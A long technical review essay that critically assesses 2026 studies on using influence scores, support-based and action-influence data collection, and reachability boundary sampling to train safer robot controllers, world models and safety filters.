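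The sign of the score is another problem. In TracIn, a positive score means that learning from an example reduced the target loss. The study's proof is consistent with this, since undoing the training step on such an example raises the loss. But the proof is meant to support the opposite proposition, and the method deletes the highest-scoring samples. Taken literally, it removes the samples that help most with high-risk cases. Li and colleagues report that 80.8% of the samples had positive scores and call these samples harmful. With the usual sign they would be helpful, as most training data should be for a model that has learned something.

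The code may use the opposite sign from the paper. If not, the improvement must have come from something else, such as the missing 315 samples or the removal of outliers through self-influence. Deleting samples by self-influence alone gave an RMSE of 3.52, compared with 3.01 for influence on high-risk cases alone and 2.83 for the combination. These differences suggest that the choice of samples mattered somewhat, but without repeated runs they could be due to chance.

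### Zero collisions against three

In one simulated layout with 16 obstacles, the robot reached its goal without a collision when it used the retrained networks, but collided three times with the original networks. With filters fixed at settings of 0.01 and 0.35, it collided two and three times respectively.

In 20 runs with a single obstacle, the robot behaved identically with the original and retrained networks. In a standard layout with several obstacles, neither network led to a collision, although the filter fixed at 0.01 led to two. Li and colleagues argue that accuracy matters only where the margin is small, as in a crowded space. This is plausible, but it means that only one layout provides evidence that the deletion prevented collisions. The three collisions in that layout are not independent, because the first can affect where the robot goes next. A small change in the predicted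 loss could also make the robot pass an obstacle on the other side and avoid all three collisions.

The fixed filters are also weak baselines, because their settings lie below the 0.5 to 2.5 range that the training data came from. The comparison therefore does not show whether a constant value within that range, such as 1, would have avoided every collision without any learning. A convincing test would run all the filters from many starting points in many crowded layouts, and include networks retrained after random deletion.

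### Finding faulty demonstrations

Nobody knew which samples in the barrier-function study were harmful. In *IF-CPS*, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by planting faulty demonstrations. They trained controllers on 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated systems, with 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the data faulty, and repeated each test with three random seeds. They measured how well the scores identified the faulty demonstrations using the *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen faulty demonstration above a sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed one gives 0.

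The table shows the averages and standard deviations with 10% of the data faulty. The combined score averages the safety, trajectory and propagated variants.

| Simulated system | Standard influence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.63 ± 0.34 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Lunar lander | 0.68 ± 0.45 | 0.67 ± 0.20 |
| Drone flying a figure of eight | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 0.67 ± 0.47 |
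| Heating in a building | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 0.73 ± 0.25 |

Across the 24 combinations of system and fault rate, Li and colleagues count 18 wins for the combined score over standard influence, two ties and four losses. Their published averages show 20 wins, three ties and one narrow loss. Either way, standard influence was a weak baseline, since it did worse than guessing in 11 of the 24 settings. On the drone with 5% faulty data, it scored 0.00 in all three runs, so reversing its ranking would have given a perfect score. Random scores are a more useful comparison, and the combined score beat them in 23 settings.

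The combined score was also unreliable on some systems. On the drone, with 20% of the demonstrations faulty, its AUROC averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what three runs scoring 1, 1 and 0 would produce. The method seems to have ranked every faulty demonstration above the sound ones in two runs and below them in the third. An engineer who relied on the third ranking would have deleted sound demonstrations and kept all the faulty ones. Yet Li and colleagues reported that deleting 30% of the data at this fault rate would catch all 20 faulty drone demonstrations. Given the average AUROC, that must describe one of the better runs.

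On the other systems, the same deletion removed 12 to 16 of the 20 faulty demonstrations. Random deletion would remove six on average, so the scores clearly help identify faulty demonstrations, but four to eight remained in the data. The deletion also removed at least ten sound demonstrations, which could matter if those include the only examples of an emergency.

There is much less evidence about the retrained controllers. In example runs, they balance the pole almost as well as the expert, keep the drone on its path again, and stop the reactor from overshooting toward its temperature limit of 400 kelvin. Li and colleagues do not report how often the retrained controllers broke a safety constraint. The 18 wins are therefore for detecting faulty data, and provide little evidence of how much deleting that data improves safety.

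### Deleting and choosing robot demonstrations

Agia and colleagues went further by measuring how often a retrained robot succeeds. They tested *CUPID*, which scores demonstrations by their effect on the robot's own runs, both for filtering the training set and for selecting extra demonstrations from a separate pool. They compared each use with random choice and with an "oracle" that was given the quality or type of every demonstration.

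The simulated tests used three tasks with 300 human demonstrations each. Filtering started from about two-thirds of them and selection from about one-third. Agia and colleagues repeated the process with three random seeds and trained 500 policies in all. The benefit depended heavily on the task:

- *Lifting an object:* About 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, so most of the demonstrations were redundant.
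- *Fitting a square nut on a peg:* Deleting almost any demonstration made the policy worse, including those that human raters considered poor.
- *Passing an object between two arms:* Filtering improved the policy. A version of *CUPID* that also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores beat a published policy, with fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations.

On the second task, removing data on the assumption that some of it must be harmful would have made the controller worse. The third task required the most precision, and Agia and colleagues suggest that poor demonstrations do more damage in such tasks. They also found that deleting data by apparent quality can work less well than deleting it at random. In the simulated tests, the version with the extra penalty beat the oracle in three of five comparisons, so human judgements of quality were not a reliable guide either.

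Agia and colleagues tested the scores on three tasks with a real robot arm. In one, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. A person slid the box in 80 of the 120 demonstrations, and in the other 40 picked it up and put it down nearer the shelf. The policy trained on all 120 always slid the box, and every attempt failed once the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the box. Policies retrained on demonstrations filtered or selected using the scores picked it up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs, about as often as with the oracle.

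In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a book on its own, so the policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, and if there was an upper book, it fell. Filtering half of the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84% (from 11 to 21 of 25 runs), which is a large difference even for so few runs. In the remaining task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, filtering and selection together improved success by 38% on average.

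The version with the extra penalty failed on the box. It treated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as poor and kept too many of the smooth sliding ones, so the robot went on sliding. The same can happen in a safety problem, because emergency manoeuvres look erratic beside routine driving and a rule that rewards smoothness may remove them.

*CUPID* succeeded with the box because 40 of the 120 demonstrations showed the robot picking it up, which still worked. If all 120 had shown the box sliding, deleting demonstrations could not have taught the robot to pick it up. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses influence scores to choose which tasks people demonstrate next, and reports higher success rates than with randomly chosen tasks.

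### A random control on real robots

Agia and colleagues plot their results for random selection but don't quote numbers. *ATHENA* reports numbers for six real-robot tasks with 120 demonstrations each. A single model trained on all 720 demonstrations succeeded in 60.0% of its trials. The success rate fell to 50.0% with a random two-thirds of the demonstrations and to 47.3% with the shortest two-thirds, where short length is a common stand-in for quality. It rose to 68.0% with the two-thirds that had the best influence scores.

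Each rate comes from 150 trials, 25 per task. Selecting data by influence score therefore produced 27 more successes than selecting it at random, which is hard to attribute to luck in the trials. The gain over training on the full dataset was only 12 successes, which chance could explain. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty to both comparisons. The result supports using influence scores to choose what to keep when engineers must discard a third of the data, but it is weaker evidence that they should discard any.

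### Noisy scores and redundant selections

Influence scores for single moments of a demonstration are noisy, partly because most moments of a test run are unrelated to the one being scored. For example, a recorded grasp may help a robot grasp an object without affecting how the robot reaches for it. Averaging the score over the whole test run can then hide the grasp's effect on the few moments where it is relevant.

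*Quality over Quantity* instead compares each recorded moment with every moment in a small set of successful validation runs, and keeps only the best match:

score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′)·g(s, a),

where g is the gradient of the policy's log-probability for an action, scaled to length one, and the maximum covers all validation moments (s′, a′). Like TracIn, the formula leaves out the inverse Hessian. On a real banana-grasping task, the maximum identified successful demonstrations better than an average did, and led to a better policy.

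Taking the maximum counts only the best match, so an example that helps with one validation moment and harms all the others still scores well. This is a drawback for safety. For instance, a demonstration of late braking could score highly at many moments because its approach to the obstacle looks just like the approach in a good demonstration.

The second problem is that selecting the highest-scoring moments one by one gave the researchers many near-copies of the grasp and too little of the reaching before it. They therefore averaged the scores over each demonstration and kept or discarded it whole. This preserved complete sequences of behaviour and gave higher success rates on the banana task. However, this method cannot keep a good emergency stop while discarding careless driving earlier in the same demonstration.

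The method worked well on datasets that mixed successes and failures. In simulation, half of the 200 demonstrations placed a drink can in the correct bin and half did not. Selection raised the share of recorded moments that came from successful demonstrations from 55.4% to 99.4%. The retrained policy succeeded in 99.2% of its runs, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which selects data with similar visual motion. On the banana task, which had 60 successful and 40 failed demonstrations, selection raised that share from 58.7% to 83.6%. The retrained policy succeeded in 86.7% of its runs, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method.

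These experiments did not include random selection, so the size of the benefit to the policy's success is uncertain. The omission hardly matters for the make-up of the data, since a random subset would contain about the same share of successes as the full dataset. The researchers also set the number of demonstrations to keep in these two tests equal to the known number of successes, which engineers would not usually know. A test without failed demonstrations started with 80 recordings of a robot moving peaches, mangoes and packets. The researchers simply kept half, choosing the 40 most useful for moving a banana, and the policy succeeded in 93.3% of its runs.

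Selecting whole demonstrations can still remove nearly all the data for one kind of situation. When *ATHENA* ranked its 720 demonstrations on a single scale, the top two-thirds included 115 of the 120 for picking up fruit but only 13 of the 120 for stacking bowls, because the raw scores were not comparable between tasks. *ATHENA* corrected this by ranking each demonstration separately by its effect on its own task and on the others, then multiplying the two results. For a car, engineers could treat emergency braking as a separate task, so that a ranking dominated by routine driving does not remove the few hard stops.

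## Equal-budget comparisons in world models

To measure what new recordings add, researchers instead use each of several collection rules to gather the same number of recordings, retrain the same model on each dataset and compare the outcomes. Several studies from 2026 did this for world models that predict video.

### A bound on regret from model error and support

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) presents CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), a method for a planner that chooses one action a from a fixed set B in each scene x. The world model generates a video of each action's predicted outcome, and the planner scores the video by a utility, such as how close a pushed block ends up to its target. Let û(x, a) be the predicted utility and μ(x, a) the true expected utility. The planner's regret is the average gap in μ between the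 best action and the action it takes.

Support enters through the weight α_π(x, a) = π(a|x)/π_b(a|x), where π is the planner and π_b is the *behaviour policy*, the one that recorded the data. The weight is large when the planner often takes an action that the recordings seldom contain. The bound comes from an earlier paper, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, and follows in three steps:

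1. Write the true utility as the prediction plus an error, μ = û + δ. The regret splits into a gap in predicted utility and a gap in errors.
2. Rewrite the gap in errors as an average over the training data, in which the difference between two weights multiplies the error. One weight belongs to the planner and the other to π*, which always takes the best action a*. An error that is the same for every action in a scene cancels, so only the remaining error δ̄ counts.
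3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes.

The result is

Reg(π) ≤ ε‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)],

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the training data, ε = ‖δ̄‖ is the model error, and û_π is the utility that the model predicts for the planner.

Suppose a car can brake gently or hard, hard braking is always best, and the planner always brakes gently. If a share p of the recordings shows hard braking, the factor multiplying ε is √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). This factor is 2.3 when p is 25%, 4.6 when p is 5% and 14.2 when p is 0.5%. With the same model error, the first term of the bound is about six times as large at 0.5% as at 25%.

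### The certificate

Engineers cannot compute this bound, because they do not know the best action in each scene. CURE instead compares the planner with the simple policy of always taking one action b:

Cert_b = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖.

The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over b, and the second is the most that model error could have contributed to it. Hats mark estimates. CURE certifies the model if Cert_b is above −τ for every action b, where τ is a tolerance. Then, with high probability, no single fixed action beats the planner by more than τ.

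This is a weak requirement for a car, because always braking hard and never braking hard are both bad policies. A planner can beat both and still fail to brake in some emergencies. CURE also computes a certificate for each scene, but that certificate requires the condition only for actions with enough support, so it cannot rule out that an unsupported action would have been better. The estimate of ε has a similar weakness, since it comes from validation clips that contain as few rare actions as the training data.

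The scene certificate nevertheless worked well in a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks on a table. Kim and colleagues scale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. The 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picture quality was not a good substitute for the certificate, since the 22% of decisions whose predicted video most closely matched the real video had an average regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 of the others.

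### Counting the missing clips

When certification fails, CURE calculates how many clips each action lacks. In training it gives extra weight to rare actions, as if the data had come from a policy that takes every action equally often. An action's weight is then (1/|B|)/π̂_b(b|x), where |B| is the number of actions. Large weights make training unstable, so CURE caps them at M. An action stays below the cap if its share of the recordings is at least 1/(|B|M). With n training clips, the deficit is

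d(x, b) = n[1/(|B|M) − π̂_b(b|x)]₊,

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

With 10,000 clips, ten actions and a cap of 20, each action needs 0.5% of the clips, or 50. An action that never appears in the recordings is 50 clips short, one that appears 20 times is 30 short, and the usual action has no shortfall. CURE draws new scene-action pairs in proportion to these shortfalls, executes the actions and retrains the model.

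The deficit is a count that doesn't use the model's predictions or its uncertainty. This avoids relying on uncertainty estimates far from the data, where they tend to be too low. But it treats all actions as equally hard to learn. Fifty clips may be enough for a smooth push but too few for one that tips the block over.

### Six ways to spend 300 clips

Kim and colleagues compared collection rules on the simulated table task, using a video model with 28 million parameters. They set the behaviour policy to depart from its default action in 25% of clips for high support, 5% for partial support and 0.5% for low support. Each rule below added 300 clips at low support.

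| Where the new clips came from | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions with missing support | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best in each scene | 0.34 |
| The actions the model was most uncertain about | 0.38 |
| More of the behaviour policy | 0.38 |
| The planner, which stays close to that policy | 0.41 |

The support rule's lead over uniform collection is tiny, and the paper gives 0.30 for the support rule in the direct comparison with some of the other rules. The lead is small because at low support almost every action except the default needs data, so the deficits are nearly equal. With ten actions, uniform collection would gather 30 clips for each, while the support rule would skip the default and gather about 33 for each of the other nine. As in the theory of unequal parameters, targeting gains little when nearly everything is equally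 worth learning.

The result for the behaviour policy is harder to explain. If it acted as it had before, only one or two of its 300 new clips would show an action other than the default. Yet adding all 300 removed 0.35 of the 0.73, about four-fifths of what the support rule achieved. New scenes or additional training may account for much of the improvement in every row. Retraining for the same length of time without new clips would help separate these effects from the choice of actions.

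Uniform collection has a clearer disadvantage when some groups of scenes already have enough data. For example, a car's recordings might include many hard stops on dry roads, a few on damp roads and almost none on ice. An even split would send two-thirds of the budget to dry and damp roads. Kim and colleagues tested this with their three support levels as the groups. CURE collected clips first from the level with the lowest average certificate, while the alternative divided them evenly. With 300 clips in total, the even split's regret was 0.020 higher than CURE's (95% interval 0.008 to 0.032). The even split needed 900 clips to reach a regret of 0.13, while CURE needed 600.

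Collecting a third fewer clips is useful, but the reduction comes from choosing which groups to collect from. Within a group that is missing nearly all its data, uniform collection still works well. The pattern held in all but one of the study's other tasks, a smooth reaching task in which the original data were already good enough.

New clips were also not always necessary. At partial support, giving rare actions more weight in training cut regret on the table task from 0.25 to 0.17, and further training on the actions that the planner favours cut it to 0.14. At low support, the same methods left regret at 0.72 to 0.73 because the data contained almost nothing to reweight. However, reweighting lowered regret at low support by 0.23 in a simulated ball-kicking task and by 0.13 on real robot videos. For the real videos, a separate model estimated the outcomes of actions that the robot had not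 taken, because nobody could execute them.

### What low regret means for safety

The utilities in these tasks measured whether a ball, block or robot arm reached its goal, and none of the reported results measured violations of a safety constraint. The fall from 0.73 to 0.29 therefore shows that the robot chose better pushes, but not whether it chose safer ones. Engineers could include a collision penalty in the utility, and the bound would still hold. But like the regret bounds for linear systems, it would limit only the average, so regret could be low even if a few decisions were very bad.

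Support-deficit collection has one advantage for safety. Unlike a rule that minimises average cost, it does not neglect emergencies just because they are rare. The deficit depends only on how often the recordings show an action in a given scene, so the rule would collect clips of hard braking close to an obstacle, but only if the pool of scenes includes emergencies. The rule also does not check what the missing action would do. Full throttle toward the obstacle is as poorly supported as hard braking, so the rule would collect as many clips of it.

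### Why expert data teach a model to ignore actions

A world model can also fail because its predictions depend too little on the action. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and a collection method, AIM, that addresses it. Suppose every recorded driver who came within 60 metres of an obstacle braked hard. A model can then predict from the current image alone that the car will slow down. If a planner uses the model to predict the result of accelerating instead, the model may still show the car slowing down.

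Bateman and colleagues found this in Four Rooms, a small grid world where they could test every state and action. A model trained on 150 expert runs predicted the expert's usual move almost regardless of the command. With 300,000 runs from the same expert, the model followed commands almost perfectly.

*Action influence* is the amount of information an action carries about the next state. It differs from an influence score, which estimates how a training example changes a model or controller. For example, a recording of a swerve can have high action influence because the swerve changed where the car went, but an influence score near zero for braking performance.

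The paper measures controllability as the model's prediction error when it is not given the action, minus its error when it is. The first theorem caps this score at the *conditional mutual information* I(A; S′|S), the number of bits the action A provides about the next state S′, given the current state S. If two actions lead to clearly different outcomes, the cap equals the unpredictability of the driver's choice, which is 1 bit for a driver who picks each action half the time and 0.08 bits for one who brakes hard 99% of the time.

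Expert data are better described as a slow source of information about actions than as one with a hard limit. Bateman and colleagues conclude that training on expert data imposes a low limit that a larger model cannot raise, but the theorem supports this only for a score computed on the expert's own mix of states and actions. It does not limit what a model can learn from the expert's few unusual actions, and the Four Rooms model with 300,000 runs learned nearly everything.

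### The reward for informative actions

AIM trains a policy to collect data that make up for this. For a step from state s to state s′ under action a, the reward is

r = [log q(a|s, s′) − log β(a|s)] + [log ρ(s) − log d(s)].

Here β is how often the existing data contain the action in that state, q is how probable the action looks once the outcome is known, d is how often the data contain the state, and ρ is how often the evaluation will visit it. Bateman and colleagues treat ρ as uniform, so the second bracket favours states that are rare in the data.

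If 1% of the recorded actions near an obstacle are hard stops and the outcome clearly reveals a hard stop, the first bracket is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. For the usual action, with β at 99%, it is about 0.01. If an action changes nothing, the first bracket is zero, because the outcome leaves q equal to β. Random scatter on gravel also leaves q equal to β, so the first bracket doesn't reward noise as scores based on total variance do. The second bracket still does, because scattered outcomes also produce rare states.

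The method collects 100 episodes at a time, then re-estimates the probabilities. It also keeps the collecting policy close to behaviour already in the data. Without that restriction, the estimated reward was high even outside the area where the robot normally works, which would have drawn the policy there.

### 500 episodes against 300,000

The main test used Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. Bateman and colleagues started with about 3,000 demonstrations from an expert policy trained by reinforcement learning, and let each method add 500 episodes. They measured *end-effector recall*, the share of the arm tip's pixels that the model predicted correctly. On runs by a weak cloned policy, AIM matched a model trained on 300,000 demonstrations, which is the basis for the paper's claim of an 85-fold reduction in data. On runs that pushed the block away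 from the goal, AIM only approached a model trained on 19,000.

A second test predicted 33 steps ahead instead of 10 and scored the block as well as the arm.

| Training episodes | Arm, cloned policy | Block, cloned policy | Arm, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
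| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 curiosity | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.276 |

AIM's gain on the arm under the cloned policy is large. However, the comparison with 300,000 demonstrations exaggerates this gain, because a hundred times more expert data raised the score only from 0.267 to 0.275. Almost any real improvement would have matched the larger dataset. On the block, AIM did no better than 300,000 demonstrations in one test and clearly worse in the other.

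The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for a simpler approach. In *recovery* episodes, a random walk repeatedly interrupts the expert, which then has to recover. The model scored higher with 3,000 of these episodes and no targeting than with AIM's 3,500 episodes in three of the four columns, though the difference is large only for the block when pushing away. This agrees with the theoretical result of Zhang and colleagues that noise during demonstrations can supply much of what expert data lack. However, engineers need to add the noise from the start, since adding 500 recovery episodes to ordinary demonstrations helped little.

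In Four Rooms, purely random actions were the best collection rule when episodes started from uniformly chosen states, but did much worse when every episode started from the same place. Most of their success therefore came from the variety of starting states, which is easy to get in a simulator but not with a real car. In Push-T, by contrast, adding random episodes did not steadily improve end-effector recall.

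Bateman and colleagues did not test ensemble disagreement. The closest method they tested was the curiosity rule in the table, which rewards errors in a learned prediction model. Neither it nor the three methods that seek out varied or distinguishable behaviours consistently improved end-effector recall, the main measure. But the curiosity reward was based only on the block's position, while end-effector recall concerns the arm. The curiosity rule did improve predictions of the block, and for pushing away it improved them more than AIM did.

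It is also unclear how much the action-influence term contributed. When Bateman and colleagues removed it and rewarded only rare states, arm recall under the cloned policy was 0.481 instead of 0.485. Rewarding only action influence gave 0.483. Estimating the reward once, without updates, gave 0.526. They trained one model per dataset, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### What controllability means for safety

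Planning with a model that is insensitive to actions is dangerous, because the model may predict that the car will stop safely whatever the planner proposes. Safe planning with a world model therefore requires controllability, but high end-effector recall does not guarantee safe planning. It shows only that the model predicts where the machine will go, which for a car is its own path. A collision also depends on other objects, and in the test with the cloned policy, AIM's model correctly predicted only about 40% of the block's pixels.

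Bateman and colleagues did not train or run a policy with the improved models, so their experiments do not show whether higher recall leads to better decisions or whether those decisions would avoid failures.

### Weak random baselines

A large gain over random sampling sometimes reflects an unlucky or unsuitable random run. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted a video model to 50 simulated manipulation tasks. They used a small extra network to predict where the model's errors would be largest, gave tasks with higher predicted error a larger share of the budget, and selected episodes at random within each task. With 7,298 of 18,244 candidate episodes, this method beat purely random selection on all nine measures of video quality and predicted motion.

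The random result looks abnormally poor. The model trained on randomly sampled data scored 0.36 on physical plausibility, lower than the 0.43 it scored before any training on the new tasks. A model trained on 6,248 other episodes from those tasks had reached 0.55. The random result also appears to come from one training run, while the targeted result averages three. In shorter runs with several budgets, targeting improved all four groups of measures only at the smallest budget, 10% of the pool. At larger budgets, it improved some measures and worsened others.

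Random sampling works poorly when important events are rare. *World Action Verifier* (2026) started with 200 uniformly sampled transitions and let each selection rule add 100 per round. Random sampling seldom included moments when the robot touched something, and an uncertainty rule improved slowly at first. The best practical rule chose transitions where the world model disagreed with a separate video model. The paper compares the rules in the second of three rounds because the differences were largest there, so the comparison overstates the typical gain.

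*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) also directs data collection with signals that predict where a model will fail. Hansen and Wang adapted a pretrained model to new environments with as few as 50 trajectories. That number is impressive, but it measures the benefit of targeting only when compared with the number of random trajectories needed for the same result.

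### Choosing which controllers to test

The same question arises when tests of finished controllers are scarce. *Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) uses a language model to set the seven cost weights of a planning controller from a written description of the task. Some of these controllers perform badly, and checking each one takes a full run in simulation or on a robot. A second model therefore predicts each controller's score from the description. The method, CERES, chooses which controllers to run so that this predictor improves quickly.

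CERES gives each description p the score

g̃(p) − λh̃(p), with g(p) = Φ(p)ᵀΣ⁻¹Φ(p),

where Φ(p) is a list of features, Σ sums the features of past tests, and tildes mean that both terms are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The first term has the same form as the epistemic variance in Bayesian linear regression. The second, h, is the logarithm of the width of a prediction interval based on similar past tests, after a correction for the predictor's systematic error. It estimates the variation that more data would not remove. CERES thus seeks missing knowledge and avoids noise. Wei and colleagues prove that for λ between 0 and 1 the chosen test keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of the largest available g.

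The gain in accuracy was small. The predictor began with a mean squared error of 0.0642 on controllers outside its training data. After 400 tests, this had fallen to 0.0578 with CERES at λ = 0.1 and 0.0591 with random sampling. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, both correspond to a typical error of about 0.24.

The difference between CERES and random sampling looks much bigger when measured by the number of tests needed to reach a target. CERES cut the error by 8% after 35 tests, and random sampling did so after 41. CERES reached the 9% target after 44 tests, but random sampling levelled off just short of it, so a slight difference in accuracy determined whether it reached the target at all. When several robots ran tests in parallel, the best version of CERES needed 9 rounds to reach the same target and random sampling needed 187.

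Adding more random tests barely changed the error, which was 0.0590 after 50 tests and 0.0591 after 400. CERES updates only the predictor's last layer, and the fixed features may limit accuracy more than the choice of tests does. Even the better predictor explained only 21% of the variation in scores, too little to screen out dangerous controllers reliably.

The predicted score combines reaching the target, speed, effort and smoothness, so it does not directly measure safety either. Avoiding noise could work against safety, because a controller that usually succeeds but occasionally crashes has widely varying scores, and the penalty on h makes CERES less likely to test it.

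## Sampling near the edge of the safe set

Most of the collection rules so far rank candidates with a model that is still being trained. Engineers who have equations for a machine's motion can instead calculate which states lie near the edge of its safe set and concentrate a safety filter's training on those states.

Suppose a filter must learn which gaps are safe for the braking car at 30 m/s. With brakes of 8 m/s², the edge lies at 56 metres. Whether a network places the edge at 70 metres or at 45, it will predict that a car 150 metres away is safe and that a car 20 metres away will crash. Only examples between 45 and 70 metres can reveal either error. Mistakes also matter most there, because the filter doesn't intervene at large gaps and can't prevent a crash at very small ones. The theory of functions with sudden jumps supports sampling at the boundary for a similar reason.

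### Why this rule needs no uncertainty score

Dallas and colleagues, at the Toyota Research Institute and Stanford University, train a network to approximate the value function

V(x) = max_u min_t ℓ(xₜ),

where ℓ is the present margin, such as the distance to the edge of a track. V is the smallest margin that will occur over a fixed horizon if the machine takes the best possible actions, so a state is safe if V is not negative. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* provides an equation that V must satisfy at every state. Training adjusts the network to reduce its violation of that equation at a set of sampled states.

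A sample here is a state at which training checks an equation, so nobody has to drive a car into that state. Uncertainty scores help when engineers do not know what an action will do, and influence scores help when they want to know how an example affects the controller. In this case, the equations of motion determine the outcome of every action and also indicate where the edge of the safe set is.

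The method depends on the accuracy of those equations. An engineer who assumed dry-road braking for a damp road would concentrate the samples around 56 metres and train the network to reproduce the wrong edge accurately.

Engineers can also use recordings to estimate the safe set, then refine the estimate in rounds by sampling near its edge. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) did this for a simple linear system. It started with a coarse grid of one-step recordings and added more where the barrier function failed its conditions and along the edge of the current estimate. With 453 recordings in all, the learned set came close to the maximal safe set.

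### Tracing near-misses backward

A path that barely stays safe touches the limit without crossing it. At that moment it must be moving along the limit, because any outward motion would carry it across. Dallas and colleagues combine this observation with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, to generate such paths in three steps:

1. Draw random safe states and use gradient descent to find end points x_T that satisfy ℓ(x_T) = 0, p_T = ∇ℓ(x_T) and p_T·ẋ_T = 0. The last condition says that the path is tangent to the limit.
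2. From each end point, integrate ẋ = f(x, u) and ṗ = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀp backward in time, always using the action u that maximises p·f(x, u).
3. Add the states along the path to the training set.

The vector p measures how much a small change in the present state would change the final margin. For the braking car, ℓ is the gap D, which shrinks at the rate v. The tangency condition then requires v = 0, so the car touches the obstacle just as it stops. At s seconds before that moment, p is (1, −s), so each extra metre per second of speed would reduce the final margin by s metres. The best action is therefore full braking, which gives v = bs and D = bs²/2 at that time. Eliminating s gives D = v²/(2b), the edge of the safe set found earlier. A car on this path at 30 m/s reaches the obstacle 3.75 seconds later.

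No such formula exists for a real car, but a computer can follow the same steps. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a computed path may not lie on the edge. They also assume that the machine cannot change direction at the limit. If it can, its safe set extends to the limit, and Dallas and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling there might work well.

### Comparison with uniform boundary sampling

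The test problem was a racing car on an oval track with 20-metre straights and 12-metre-radius turns. The car had to stay within 3 metres of the centreline. Its model had eight state variables, including speed, sideslip and steering angle.

Both sampling rules drew 40% of their samples from the interior of the safe set and the other 60% either from the backward paths or from uniform sampling along the boundary. Dallas and colleagues shifted the boundary samples sideways by up to 10 centimetres so that they included both safe and unsafe states. For each setting, they trained four networks with different random seeds.

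After 30,000 training epochs, the backward paths reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 for a network with two hidden layers, and from 0.50 to 0.45 for one with three. The gap narrowed with longer training, as failure rates fell to about 0.08. The backward paths also gave significantly lower failure rates at every dataset size tested, with training fixed at 50,000 epochs.

The benefit remained at longer horizons. With a three-layer network trained for 70,000 epochs, the failure rate fell from 0.35 to 0.16 for a horizon of 4.5 seconds and from 0.47 to 0.36 for 6 seconds. A longer horizon can move the edge of the safe set away from the physical limit. At 30 m/s, the braking car can avoid the obstacle for one second from any gap above 26 metres, but it needs a gap of 56 metres to avoid it for four seconds.

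Dallas and colleagues also measured how well each learned safe set matched a reference set. The score is the volume the two sets share divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Hidden layers | Epochs | Backward paths | Uniform boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
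| 3 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The paper marks every difference as statistically significant except the one for three layers at 30,000 epochs. Increasing the number of samples from 45,000 to 60,000 did not close the gap. The score for uniform sampling stayed at about 0.5 with two layers and fell from 0.63 to 0.57 with three, although that fall is within the spread between seeds.

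The baseline may have been weak. "Uniform boundary" appears to mean states spread along the edge of the track, many of which are easy to classify. In the braking example, such samples would have almost no gap and random speeds, so it would already be too late to brake in nearly all of them. The backward paths supply the useful states 56 metres away, but Dallas and colleagues did not compare these paths with simpler ways of finding such states.

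### What the overlap scores leave out

The reference set was also a learned approximation, because nobody can compute the exact safe set for this car. It came from a three-layer network trained for 300,000 epochs on 110,000 samples. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) warns that value functions learned this way can deviate substantially from the true ones. If the reference network's samples also came from backward paths, the comparison would favour networks trained on similar samples.

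Even with a perfect reference, a score of 0.75 would be well short of accurate. For two sets of equal size, it means that about one-seventh of each lies outside the other. Like average squared error, the score also counts both kinds of mislabelling equally. In the example that Dallas and colleagues plot, uniform sampling produced a safe set that was too large, which is the dangerous kind of mistake.

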